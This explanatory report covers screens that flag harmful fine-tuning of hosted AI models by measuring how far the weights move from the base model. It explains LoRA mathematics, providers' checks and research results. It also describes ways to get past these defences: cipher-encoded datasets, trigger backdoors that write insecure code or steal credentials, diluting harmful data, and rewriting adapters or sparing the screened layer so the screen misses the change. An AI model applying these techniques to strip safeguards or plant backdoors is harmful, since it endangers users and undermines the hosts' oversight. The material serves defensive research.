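# Detecting harmful fine-tuning requests from the parameter changes they induce

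## What is a parameter-change screen, and where would a hosting service use one?

Companies that host AI models often let customers adapt a model to their own purposes. This changes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A parameter-change screen is a test the host runs on that change. The host subtracts the original weights from the adapted ones and reduces the difference to a score. It flags the job as possible misuse if the score crosses a threshold, or if the difference resembles those from known harmful jobs. The host could then refuse the job, send it for human review or run further tests.

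The calculation requires the adapted weights, but not the customer's data or any output from the adapted model. A host can therefore screen a job only after training has started to change the weights, not when the customer requests it.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most customers adapt a model by fine-tuning. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) defines this as training a model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. The base model is the model as the provider released it. The training program runs the model on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. The training recipe is the full set of training settings, including the number of steps and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

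A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. If W is one matrix of the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight update is ΔW = W′ − W. A full fine-tune can change every entry of every matrix. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product supplies the update:

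ΔW = (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and their product BA has the same shape as W. The person training the model sets the rank r, usually between 4 and 64, and the scaling constant α. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 between them, or 1/128 as many.

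A LoRA adapter is a small file that holds one such pair for each matrix the customer chose to adapt, along with a configuration file. Fireworks AI rents out computing for open models, and its *Deploying Trained Models* describes two ways it uses an adapter. It can add the product BA to the base weights once, at deployment, or keep the adapter separate and apply it when a request needs it, so that many adapters share one copy of the base model. Either way, the host has B and A and can compute ΔW with one multiplication per matrix. It also needs the configuration file, because doubling α doubles the update without changing B or A. Groq, another hosting company, requires customers to state both α and r when they upload an adapter.

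### Three routes from customer to host

When the customer sends a **dataset**, the provider does the training, so it has the examples, the weights before and after, and a record of the training settings. The customer may choose some of those settings. For example, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lets customers set the number of passes through the data, the adapter size and a multiplier on the recommended learning rate. Two honest customers with similar data can therefore get quite different weight updates, though the provider knows which settings each one used.

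OpenAI's service also works from datasets, but the company is closing it. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

The customer trains elsewhere and uploads a finished **adapter** as LoRA files. Fireworks AI's *Custom Models* and Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* explain how to do this, and Together AI accepts adapters trained on or off its platform. The host sees B, A, r, α and the name of the base model. It does not see the training data, and it has no reliable record of the learning rate or the number of steps. It controls little beyond the format. For example, Fireworks accepts ranks from 4 to 64, and Cloudflare accepts ranks up to 32.

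**A full model.** The customer uploads a complete set of weights. Fireworks and Together AI also allow this, Microsoft lets customers import a custom model into its Foundry platform, and AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* describes the equivalent for Amazon Bedrock. The host has to find the right base model before it can subtract anything, which is not always possible. AWS accepts ordinary fine-tunes, but also models with a changed vocabulary, which can alter the shape of some matrices, and models trained from scratch, which have no base. If the customer fine-tuned a slightly different release than the host assumes, the subtraction would mix the customer's changes with the differences between the two releases.

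Model-sharing sites also receive uploads, in far greater numbers. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters trained on CivitAI, a site for image models, in a single month, which is too many to inspect by hand.

### The misuse that a screen would target

One target is harmful compliance, which means answering requests that the base model's developer trained it to refuse. In the research behind the Stanford HAI brief, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it respond to most harmful prompts, including requests for malware. The researchers had not trained the model on those tasks, and they concluded that the fine-tuning had removed safeguards rather than taught new behaviour.

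Another is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) includes one in a set of attacks on fine-tuning services. In that attack, a model is trained to write insecure code when a certain string appears in the prompt. Someone who tests the model without the string may find nothing wrong.

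The remaining target is specialisation in illegal content. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied adapters that specialise image models in child sexual abuse material, including adapters that offenders make to depict particular children. They counted an adapter as harmful only if someone had trained it directly on such material. This definition leaves out adapters that become harmful only in combination with others, but it gives a definite label to each adapter in a reference set, the fine-tunes of known purpose against which a host compares a new one.

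These jobs are very different training tasks. Removing refusals from a chat model affects its answers to a wide range of prompts, while a backdoor is designed to leave nearly all of the model's behaviour unchanged. A screen that works for one job may well fail for another, and results for image adapters do not necessarily apply to language models.

### Why hosts look beyond the training data

The obvious way to check fine-tuning for harm is to read the training examples, which a host can't do when a customer uploads only a finished adapter or model. Even when the host has the examples, privacy can restrict how it uses them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a 2025 version covering GPT-4o and related models, promises customers that evaluations run in private workspaces and that the service keeps only the final verdict on whether the model is deployable. An investigator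 who became suspicious later could not count on finding the training data in the evaluation records.

Harmful datasets are harder to detect when each example looks harmless on its own. Egler and colleagues assembled eight attacks from earlier research, ran them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and found that the resulting models got past the existing defences. One attack uses a dataset that teaches the model a substitution cipher and contains harmful content only in encoded form. The attacker later sends an encoded request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and decodes the reply. Another attack trained a model only on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, and the trained model picked up some of the misaligned model's tendencies. A filter that judges examples one at a time would find very little evidence of harm in either dataset.

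Testing the finished model's answers avoids the need for data, but the tester has to know what to ask. The cipher model, for example, gives harmful answers only to encoded requests. Testing for child sexual abuse material may also be a crime. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that attempting to generate such images is unlawful in the United States and elsewhere, whatever the purpose. They therefore consider an auditor who has only the base model and the adapter. A hosting service is in the same position when it receives an uploaded adapter that it cannot lawfully test.

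### Checks that providers describe

Providers' own documentation gives a fair idea of what they check, or at least of what they tell customers they check.

| Provider | What the customer sends | Checks and requirements described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dataset | Tests of the finished model in 13 safety categories |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Dataset | Harmful content in the data before training; harmful answers from the model afterwards |
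| Fireworks AI | Adapter or full model | Required files, format, architecture; a trial run on a sample image for models that accept images |
| Cloudflare | Adapter | Supported base model, rank, file size, file names |
| Groq | Adapter | Supported base model type, rank, file format, configuration fields |
| AWS (Bedrock import) | Full model | File format, size, supported architecture |

Nearly all the checks for misuse are on the dataset route. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists categories such as hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice, each with its own pass mark, and the company blocks a model that fails too many test questions in any of them. It also screens the training file, judging by an error message a customer quoted on its forum in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation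 tool and none was flagged, so the file check appears to differ from that tool. Microsoft's checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and customers cannot change the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded in late 2025 that Google's tuning service had safety mitigations in place.

Published checks on uploaded models mostly concern whether the files will run. AWS's *Submit a model import job* mentions one validation during import, that the model has a compatible architecture. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models, runs every file through a malware scanner, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes an additional check on pickle, a file format for weights that can execute hidden code when someone opens it. Both scans protect the computer of the person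 who downloads the model, but neither checks how the model behaves. CivitAI relies on reports from users and outside parties to find harmful models, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues.

None of this documentation describes a screen that compares a customer's weights with the base model's. A provider could be running one without disclosing it, because an attacker who knows the threshold can try to keep the parameter changes below it. But as far as public information shows, parameter-change screening is a research proposal, not an established practice. It would fit best in the upload routes, where the host has the weights but not the training data, and describes no other check for misuse.

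### How to score a screen

Any screen makes two kinds of mistake, missing harmful jobs and flagging benign ones. The true positive rate is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign jobs it flags.

Suppose a host tests a screen on nine past jobs whose purpose it knows. The four harmful jobs score 9, 7, 6 and 4, and the five benign jobs score 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. If the host flags every job that scores 6 or more, it catches three of the four harmful jobs, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five benign jobs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 eliminates the false positives but lowers the true positive rate to 25%.

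Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The nine jobs form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign job. The harmful job with a score of 9 ranks above all five benign jobs, those with scores of 7 and 6 rank above four each, and the one with a score of 4 ranks above three. The harmful job therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect screen would give 1.

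A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful screen, because AUROC gives weight to thresholds that would flag far more customers than any host could tolerate. Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent, an AI system that investigates fine-tuning jobs and gives each a risk score. With access only to the training data, the agent had an AUROC of 0.849 and caught 23.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. With its full set of tools, it had a lower AUROC of 0.811 but caught 56.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate. A host willing to flag 1% of honest customers would do better with the second version.

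## How is the distance from the base weights measured?

A parameter-change screen reduces the weight update ΔW, which can have billions of entries, to a few numbers. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) groups these numbers into magnitude, shape and direction. Magnitude is how far the weights moved, shape is how the movement is spread within a matrix, and direction is which way they moved. Two fine-tuning jobs can match on one of these and differ on the others.

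### Size, shape and direction

The usual measure of the size of ΔW is the Frobenius norm, written ‖ΔW‖ here, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is the straight-line distance between W and W′ if each matrix is treated as one long list of numbers. For a whole model, the host adds up the squares across all the changed matrices before taking the root. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this total, the update norm, as a simple baseline.

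The other measures depend on the singular values of ΔW. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into separate pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the layer's output. A piece's singular value measures how strong its effect is. The singular values are written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and an adapter of rank r has at most r above zero.

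| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | Total size of the change |
| Spectral norm | σ₁ | The most the update can add to the output, for an input of length 1 |
| Stable rank | ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁² | Roughly how many pieces share the change; 1 if a single piece makes all of it |
| Singular-value entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the σ | How evenly the pieces share the change; 0 if a single piece makes all of it |
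| Effective rank | e raised to the entropy | The entropy restated as a number of equally strong pieces |
| Cosine between two updates | Sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two norms | Whether two updates point the same way (1), at right angles (0) or in opposite ways (−1) |

Paul also measures direction one piece at a time, by comparing the main output patterns of an update with those of an average benign adapter. Such a comparison has to ignore signs, because flipping the signs of both the input and output patterns of a piece leaves the piece unchanged.

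*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why these measures are applied to ΔW rather than to the fine-tuned weights W′. If the norm of ΔW is 1% of the norm of W, fine-tuning cannot have shifted any singular value of the matrix by more than 1% of that norm, so the statistics of W′ are mostly those of W. Subtracting W removes this background exactly. The paper adds that a network can learn a lot while its weights barely move, so a small norm of ΔW doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

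### A worked example

Suppose an adapter has α/r = 2, the column vector B = (3, 4)ᵀ and the row vector A = (0, 1). The product BA is [[0, 3], [0, 4]], and doubling it gives the update X = [[0, 6], [0, 8]]. By comparison, the update Y = [[6, 0], [0, 8]] needs an adapter of rank 2 or more.

| | X | Y | X doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Singular values | 10, 0 | 8, 6 | 20, 0 |
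| Stable rank | 1 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Singular-value entropy | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Cosine with X | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

X and Y both have norm √(36 + 64) = 10. But the output of X depends only on the second number in the input and always lies along the line (3, 4), while Y acts on each input separately. The stable rank reflects this difference, since it is 100/100 = 1 for X and 100/64 = 1.56 for Y. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two norms. Only the bottom-right entries contribute to the sum, so the cosine is (8 × 8)/(10 × 10) = 0.64.

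A screen based only on the norm would give X and Y the same score. It would also score X doubled twice as high as X, although both move the model in the same direction. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) found that, in real adapters for image models, the leading singular direction encodes the subject of training and persists when the size of the update changes, when noise is added, and when the adapter is stored at lower numerical precision.

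### Computing the measures from an adapter file

An uploaded adapter contains two matrices, B and A, and measuring them separately can give different results for the same update, because many different pairs produce it. In the example, doubling B to (6, 8)ᵀ and halving A to (0, 0.5) leaves X unchanged but raises the norm of B from 5 to 10. More generally, Bao and colleagues show that for any invertible r × r matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the model unchanged.

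A customer could therefore rewrite the file to change any score that depends on B and A separately, without reducing the adapter's performance. One feature in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in adapters, has this weakness because it compares the norm of B with the norm of A. The feature may still be informative about adapters that nobody has tampered with, but a host could not rely on it against an attacker who knew about it.

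The host does not have to build the full product to measure it. The squared norm of any matrix M equals tr(MᵀM), where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Putting BA in place of M gives

‖BA‖² = tr(AᵀBᵀBA) = tr(BᵀB · AAᵀ)

The last step works because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace. BᵀB and AAᵀ are both r × r. In the example they are the single numbers 25 and 1, so ‖BA‖ = √(25 × 1) = 5, and multiplying by α/r = 2 gives 10 again. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, building BA takes about 268 million multiplications, while BᵀB and AAᵀ together take about 2 million.

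The same shortcut gives the cosine between two adapters, even if their ranks differ. The sum of the products of matching entries is tr(B₁ᵀB₂ · A₂A₁ᵀ), multiplied by both scaling factors. A host that keeps a reference set can compute the comparisons within it once and store them, so each new adapter only has to be compared with the stored ones.

Computing the singular values takes one more step. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) split B into Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ into Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The r × r matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA. The host still has to multiply these values by α/r.

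These calculations take little compute. *Token-Level Generalization* computed a norm statistic for an adapter with 196 pairs of matrices in less than a second on one processor core, without running the model. A full fine-tune has no small factors, so the host must subtract complete matrices, but the norm is still easy to compute. Computing a complete set of singular values takes much more compute, though standard methods can find the largest few without computing the rest.

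### What makes the norm grow, whatever the data

**Training steps.** Longer training runs usually end further from the base model. Bao and colleagues trained four language models on harmful compliance, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and measured the norm of the updates at five points between 10 and 200 steps. It grew substantially in all three cases. Paul compared two sets of adapters made with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. One set was trained to prefer harmful answers and the other to prefer unhelpful ones. The two sets had the same magnitudes at equal step counts, although this check used only six adapters.

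*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average squared entry of a LoRA update grows in proportion to the number of steps early in training, if each step's correction behaves like random noise. The norm then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps would double it. Real corrections often keep pointing the same way, which would make the norm grow faster.

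**Learning rate and scaling.** Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant, which adapts the size of each adjustment to the recent history of each weight. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that, under Adam, the main part of each step's change is proportional to α times the learning rate. Some customers set α equal to the rank and others to twice the rank. In the paper's experiments, the best values were 256 or more, at the low learning rates typical of full fine-tuning. Honest customers training at rank 16 might therefore set α to 16, 32 or 256. The best learning rate falls as α rises, which would cancel part of the resulting difference in the size of the changes.

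Adapters can also use different scaling rules. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) proposes multiplying BA by α/√r instead of α/r. A screen that assumed α/r for such an adapter would underestimate the norm by a factor of √r, which is 4 at rank 16. The host has to establish which rule applies before measuring the norm.

The effect of rank on the norm depends on how the customer sets α. In the approximation by Zhang and colleagues, the average squared entry of one step's change is proportional to the rank times the square of α/r, the number that multiplies BA, other things being equal. If a customer raises the rank from 16 to 64 and leaves α fixed, the multiplier falls to a quarter and the norm of the change halves. If the customer instead keeps α at twice the rank, the multiplier stays at 2 and the norm doubles.

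Standard LoRA starts with B at zero, so BA is zero before training. PiSSA instead starts B and A from the base matrix's largest singular values and their singular vectors. With PiSSA, the change is the final product minus the starting product, and a host that multiplied only the final B and A would count the starting values as part of the change. Zhang and colleagues show that larger starting values make the update grow faster. In a small five-layer network, they found different combinations of learning rate, scaling and starting size that made training follow the same path. The learning rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how large an update to expect.

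The total norm depends on how many matrices are adapted. Paul adapted two in each of a model's 28 layers, 56 in all, while *Token-Level Generalization* adapted seven in each of 28 layers, 196 in all. If every matrix moved equally far, adapting 196 instead of 56 would make the total norm about 1.9 times as large (the square root of 196/56).

The shape of the weight update also depends on the training settings. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) trained adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, on one sentence-classification task. At adapter rank 768, the effective rank of the updates stayed below 50 when α was fixed at 8, but was much higher when α was twice the adapter rank.

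### Correcting for the recipe

One correction is to divide the norm of each matrix's update by the norm of the base matrix. An update norm of 10 is 5% of a base norm of 200, but 50% of a base norm of 20. The ratio lets a host see which layers a job changed most relative to their original weights. It still depends on the training recipe, because a higher learning rate can raise the ratio in every layer.

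*Token-Level Generalization* instead corrects for matrix size by dividing each norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change per entry. The corrected norms were still not comparable between models. With the same recipe and task, their spread across matrices was only about 0.6 times as large in a clean 7-billion-parameter model as in a clean 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, so a threshold set on one would not suit the other.

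A better comparison is with a matched control, a benign fine-tune made with the same recipe. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for models with a backdoor that sends a user's credentials to an attacker. Their control used the same data without the poisoned half. They measured distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the weights before and after training. Unlike the Frobenius norm, it ignores each weight's position in the matrix.

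| Model | Benign control | Backdoored model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored model moved further in both cases, including when Pallakonda and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of steps. But the benign 8B model moved more than four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no single threshold on the raw distance could separate benign from backdoored models across the two sizes. A threshold on the ratio to the control could.

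A host needs several controls for each recipe, because the distance also varies by chance. In the 7-billion-parameter models in *Token-Level Generalization*, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values, shifted the norm statistic by up to 6.4 millionths, while changing the number of poisoned examples under a fixed seed shifted it by at most 2.7 millionths. Suppose five benign runs have norms of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is about 1.6, so a job with a norm of 14 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The same norm would be unremarkable if benign runs ranged from 5 to 20.

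This is practical when the customer sends a dataset, because the provider can train controls for the common settings in advance. When the customer uploads an adapter, the host must rely on the customer to report the learning rate and number of steps. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how inaccurate the reported settings can be before the comparison fails.

Dividing the parameter change by its size, so that only its direction is scored, avoids some of this work. Bao and colleagues varied the learning rate, number of steps, rank and α one at a time, in 756 runs. Across these settings, a score based on similarity to known fine-tunes ranked jobs by their share of harmful training data in almost the same order. But the scale of the scores changed with the settings, so a threshold set for one recipe could still be wrong for another.

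### From submitted file to flag

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe a complete screen for backdoored adapters. With the checks that a host would need to add at the start, it works like this:

1. The host reads the configuration file and establishes the base model, the rank, α, the scaling rule and which matrices the adapter changes.
2. It computes the update for four matrices in layer 21, the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention mechanism, which controls how the model combines information from different parts of a text.
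3. It takes five measurements of each update. These are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The result is 20 numbers per adapter.
4. It standardises each number by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both taken from the reference set.
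5. It combines the 20 results into a score between 0 and 1, using logistic regression. This is a weighted sum, with weights fitted to adapters of known purpose, that a formula converts to the 0–1 range.
6. It flags the adapter if the score reaches the threshold.

The reference set for each base model had 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. The researchers used a random 80% to fit the weights and the other 20% to set the threshold. If every backdoored adapter in the 20% scored above every benign one, they put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest backdoored score. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the threshold would be 0.3. If the scores overlapped, they chose the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. A host would more likely choose a threshold based on how many false alarms it could handle.

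Reading a single layer takes little computation, but the choice of layer affects how well the screen separates benign from backdoored adapters. On the researchers' combined measure of separation, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79. Changing the rank from 8 to 32 at layer 21 raised the score only from 0.61 to 0.75. An attacker who knew which layer the host read could leave that layer unchanged, and the screen would measure an update of zero.

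According to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the host would have to repeat the fitting for each new family of base models, and Paul's results suggest repeating it for each training method too. Paul fitted a classifier to adapters made by preference training, then tested it on adapters made by writing a chosen change directly into the weights, without training. The classifier scored all of the directly written adapters as healthier than every preference-trained one, including the preference-trained adapters built to weaken the model's refusals.

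## Does harmful fine-tuning move a model further than benign fine-tuning?

The update norm can help a screen only if harmful jobs tend to have larger or smaller norms than benign jobs with the same training recipe. There are reasonable arguments for either direction, and experiments have found both. In the most direct comparison, harmful jobs moved the model further than benign jobs when most of their data was harmful, but hardly differed from them when the harmful share was small.

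### Why harmful jobs might move further

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a customer who wants a model to comply has to counteract that training. The model initially gives the customer's example answers a low probability, which leaves a large error to correct. A benign job, such as teaching the model a company's style for support emails, often starts with a much smaller error.

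A larger error doesn't necessarily move the parameters further, because Adam rescales each step. The distance depends heavily on whether successive steps point in similar directions. A hundred steps of length 1 end 100 units from the start if they all point the same way, but only 10 units away if each is at right angles to all the others. Examples of harmful compliance all push the model to answer instead of refusing, so their steps might be more closely aligned than those from a varied benign dataset.

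Some defences against harmful fine-tuning rest on a related assumption, that a model near its base is safe. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, give two examples, Lisa and elastic weight consolidation. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples. It also limits how far the weights drift with a proximal term, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. This is an extra penalty in the training loss, usually of the form

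(λ/2) ‖W′ − W_ref‖²

where W_ref is a reference set of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling the distance from the reference weights quadruples the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers developed to stop networks forgetting earlier tasks, gives each weight its own penalty, heavier for the weights that mattered most to those tasks.

If models that stayed close to their original parameters always kept their safeguards, a host could clear any fine-tuning job that moved the model less than some threshold distance. The host still could not flag every job above the threshold, because benign jobs might move the model just as far. A screen based on the size of the change would work only if harmful jobs moved the model far and benign ones did not, which is a stronger assumption than the one these defences rely on.

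### Why harmful jobs might move less

A model may already be able to answer a harmful request and refuse only because of a fairly slight adjustment late in its training. Undoing that adjustment could take a much smaller parameter change than teaching the model a skill it lacks.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) summarises two explanations for why fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. One is that safety training is brittle, and the other is that the original model resists alignment, which would make it easy to push back towards its earlier behaviour. Under either explanation, a small change to the parameters could do a lot of damage.

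Research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples such as insecure code, points the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. A model that learns a behaviour in fewer steps would probably also move less, since the norm of the parameter change grows with training. But ease of learning doesn't measure distance, and it depends on the data as well as the behaviour. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same training content in a different format, for example as code instead of advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

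### Harmful behaviour close to the base model

To test whether staying close to the base model keeps a model safe, Lu and colleagues trained on harmful examples under a strict limit on distance. Harmful behaviour returned within 1 unit of the base model, whereas models trained on benign tasks ended more than 2 units away. Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful run, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score (the percentage of answers that an automated moderation model labels harmful) rose from 8 to 73.

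The weights kept moving even though their distance from the base stayed almost constant. Points 0.9 units from the base form a sphere, and the weights can move a long way across its surface during training. Two sets of weights at distances of 0.90 and 0.88 from the base can be up to 1.78 units apart if they lie on opposite sides of it.

A screen that flagged large distances would have ranked these benign runs as more suspicious than the harmful one. The experiment shows that a small parameter change can still be harmful. But the distance limit constrained only the harmful run, so it does not show that an ordinary harmful job moves a model less than a benign one. The distances are also specific to this set-up, so a host could not use 1 or 2 units as a threshold for its own jobs.

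Lu and colleagues also compared Lisa with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful examples made up 10% of each dataset, and the rest came from one benign task.

| Benign task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Lisa | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 67.8 | 52.5 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 69.7 | 58.7 | 91.0 | 89.6 |
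| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 71.1 | 40.4 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 74.2 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 37.9 |

Lisa lowered the harmful score on every task, but on average more than half of the answers were still harmful. Its largest safety gain, on maths, came with its largest loss of accuracy, which suggests that it restricted learning in general. Some of the safety gain may come from the safety examples that Lisa mixes in, so the table probably overstates the benefit of limiting how far the parameters move.

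Peng and colleagues give a mathematical reason why limiting the weight update may not be enough. They consider a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and applies a function f to each entry of the result. Fine-tuning can change both W and h, and the output then changes by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(Wh) ⊙ (W Δh + ΔW h)

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A limit on ΔW keeps the second term in the brackets small. It does not limit the first term, in which the original weights act on a changed input. Suppose W can stretch an input up to tenfold, the input has length 1, and the slope of f is never more than 1. A weight change with spectral norm 0.1 then shifts the output by at most 0.1, but a shift of 0.1 in the input can change the output by up to 1.

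For a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if the weights of some earlier layer have changed, so Peng and colleagues go too far in treating Δh and ΔW as independent. If every ΔW were zero, every Δh would be zero too, and the model could not become harmful. The equation does show how later layers can amplify small changes in earlier ones, so a small total norm does not guarantee a small change in the model's answers.

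### Harmful and benign jobs with the same recipe

Bao and colleagues trained harmful and benign jobs in the same way and used the update norm as a baseline score. They worked with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each model received three kinds of training:

- **Harmful compliance:** harmful requests with harmful answers, from two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails.
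- **Refusal:** harmful requests from the same datasets, each with one of eight fixed refusals as its answer.
- **Benign:** general conversation, school maths problems and short Python exercises.

The standard setup was a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices of every layer, with α = 16 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Each job trained for 100 steps of 16 examples each, so it went through a typical dataset of 100 examples about 16 times.

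They calculated an AUROC for each model, counting a larger norm as more suspicious, and averaged it over the four models.

| Comparison | AUROC of the update norm |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance and benign jobs, standard data and recipe | 0.71 |
| Harmful compliance and refusal jobs, with the same prompts, order and random seed | 0.74 |
| Harmful data from a different public dataset than the reference set | 0.64 |
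| Newly assembled data that shares no prompts with the reference set | 0.70 |

All four values are above 0.5, so harmful jobs tended to move the model further than benign ones, but the overlap was large. At an AUROC of 0.71, the benign job has the larger norm in 29% of random pairs of one benign and one harmful job. How many customers would be wrongly flagged depends on the threshold. TRACE, a score that Bao and colleagues built from the direction of the update, reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00 in the same four settings.

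The last two rows measure the norm on other batches of jobs. They do not test how well it works on unfamiliar data, because the norm does not use a reference set. In the third row, harmful examples made up only 5% to 50% of each job's data, which may be why the AUROC was lowest there.

A breakdown by harmful share shows how much the average conceals.

| Harmful share of the data | AUROC against benign jobs | AUROC against matched refusal jobs |
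|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The norm separated harmful jobs from benign ones no better than guessing at a harmful share of 1%, and almost perfectly at 100%. The values in the last column are rough because each model had only ten matched pairs at shares up to 10% and five at higher shares. The dip at 10% may well be due to chance.

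The perfect scores against refusal jobs may be partly due to how easy those jobs were. At a 100% share, a refusal job teaches the model to give one of eight stock refusals to requests it would mostly refuse anyway, so there is little to learn. The value of 0.96 against benign jobs is better evidence, but the benign data also covered things these models already do fairly well, so it barely tests whether learning a new skill requires a large update. Teaching a model a language it hardly knows might produce a larger update than any of these harmful jobs.

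The norm performed worst when the harmful share was low, but a low share can still do serious damage. In a separate experiment, Bao and colleagues trained models on 10,000 examples, 1% of them harmful, and then attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. The attacks succeeded more often than on matched models trained to refuse the same requests, by 38 percentage points for Llama and about 12 for Qwen. With ordinary fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues measured a harmful score of 67.9 at a harmful share of 5%, almost the same as the 67.8 at 10%. An attacker can therefore dilute the harmful examples until the norm is of little use for detecting them and still remove much of the model's safety training.

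### The effect of training length

All these comparisons fixed the number of training steps at 100 or otherwise matched it, but a host cannot expect its customers to train for the same number of steps. Bao and colleagues found that the norm grows with training in harmful, refusal and benign runs alike.

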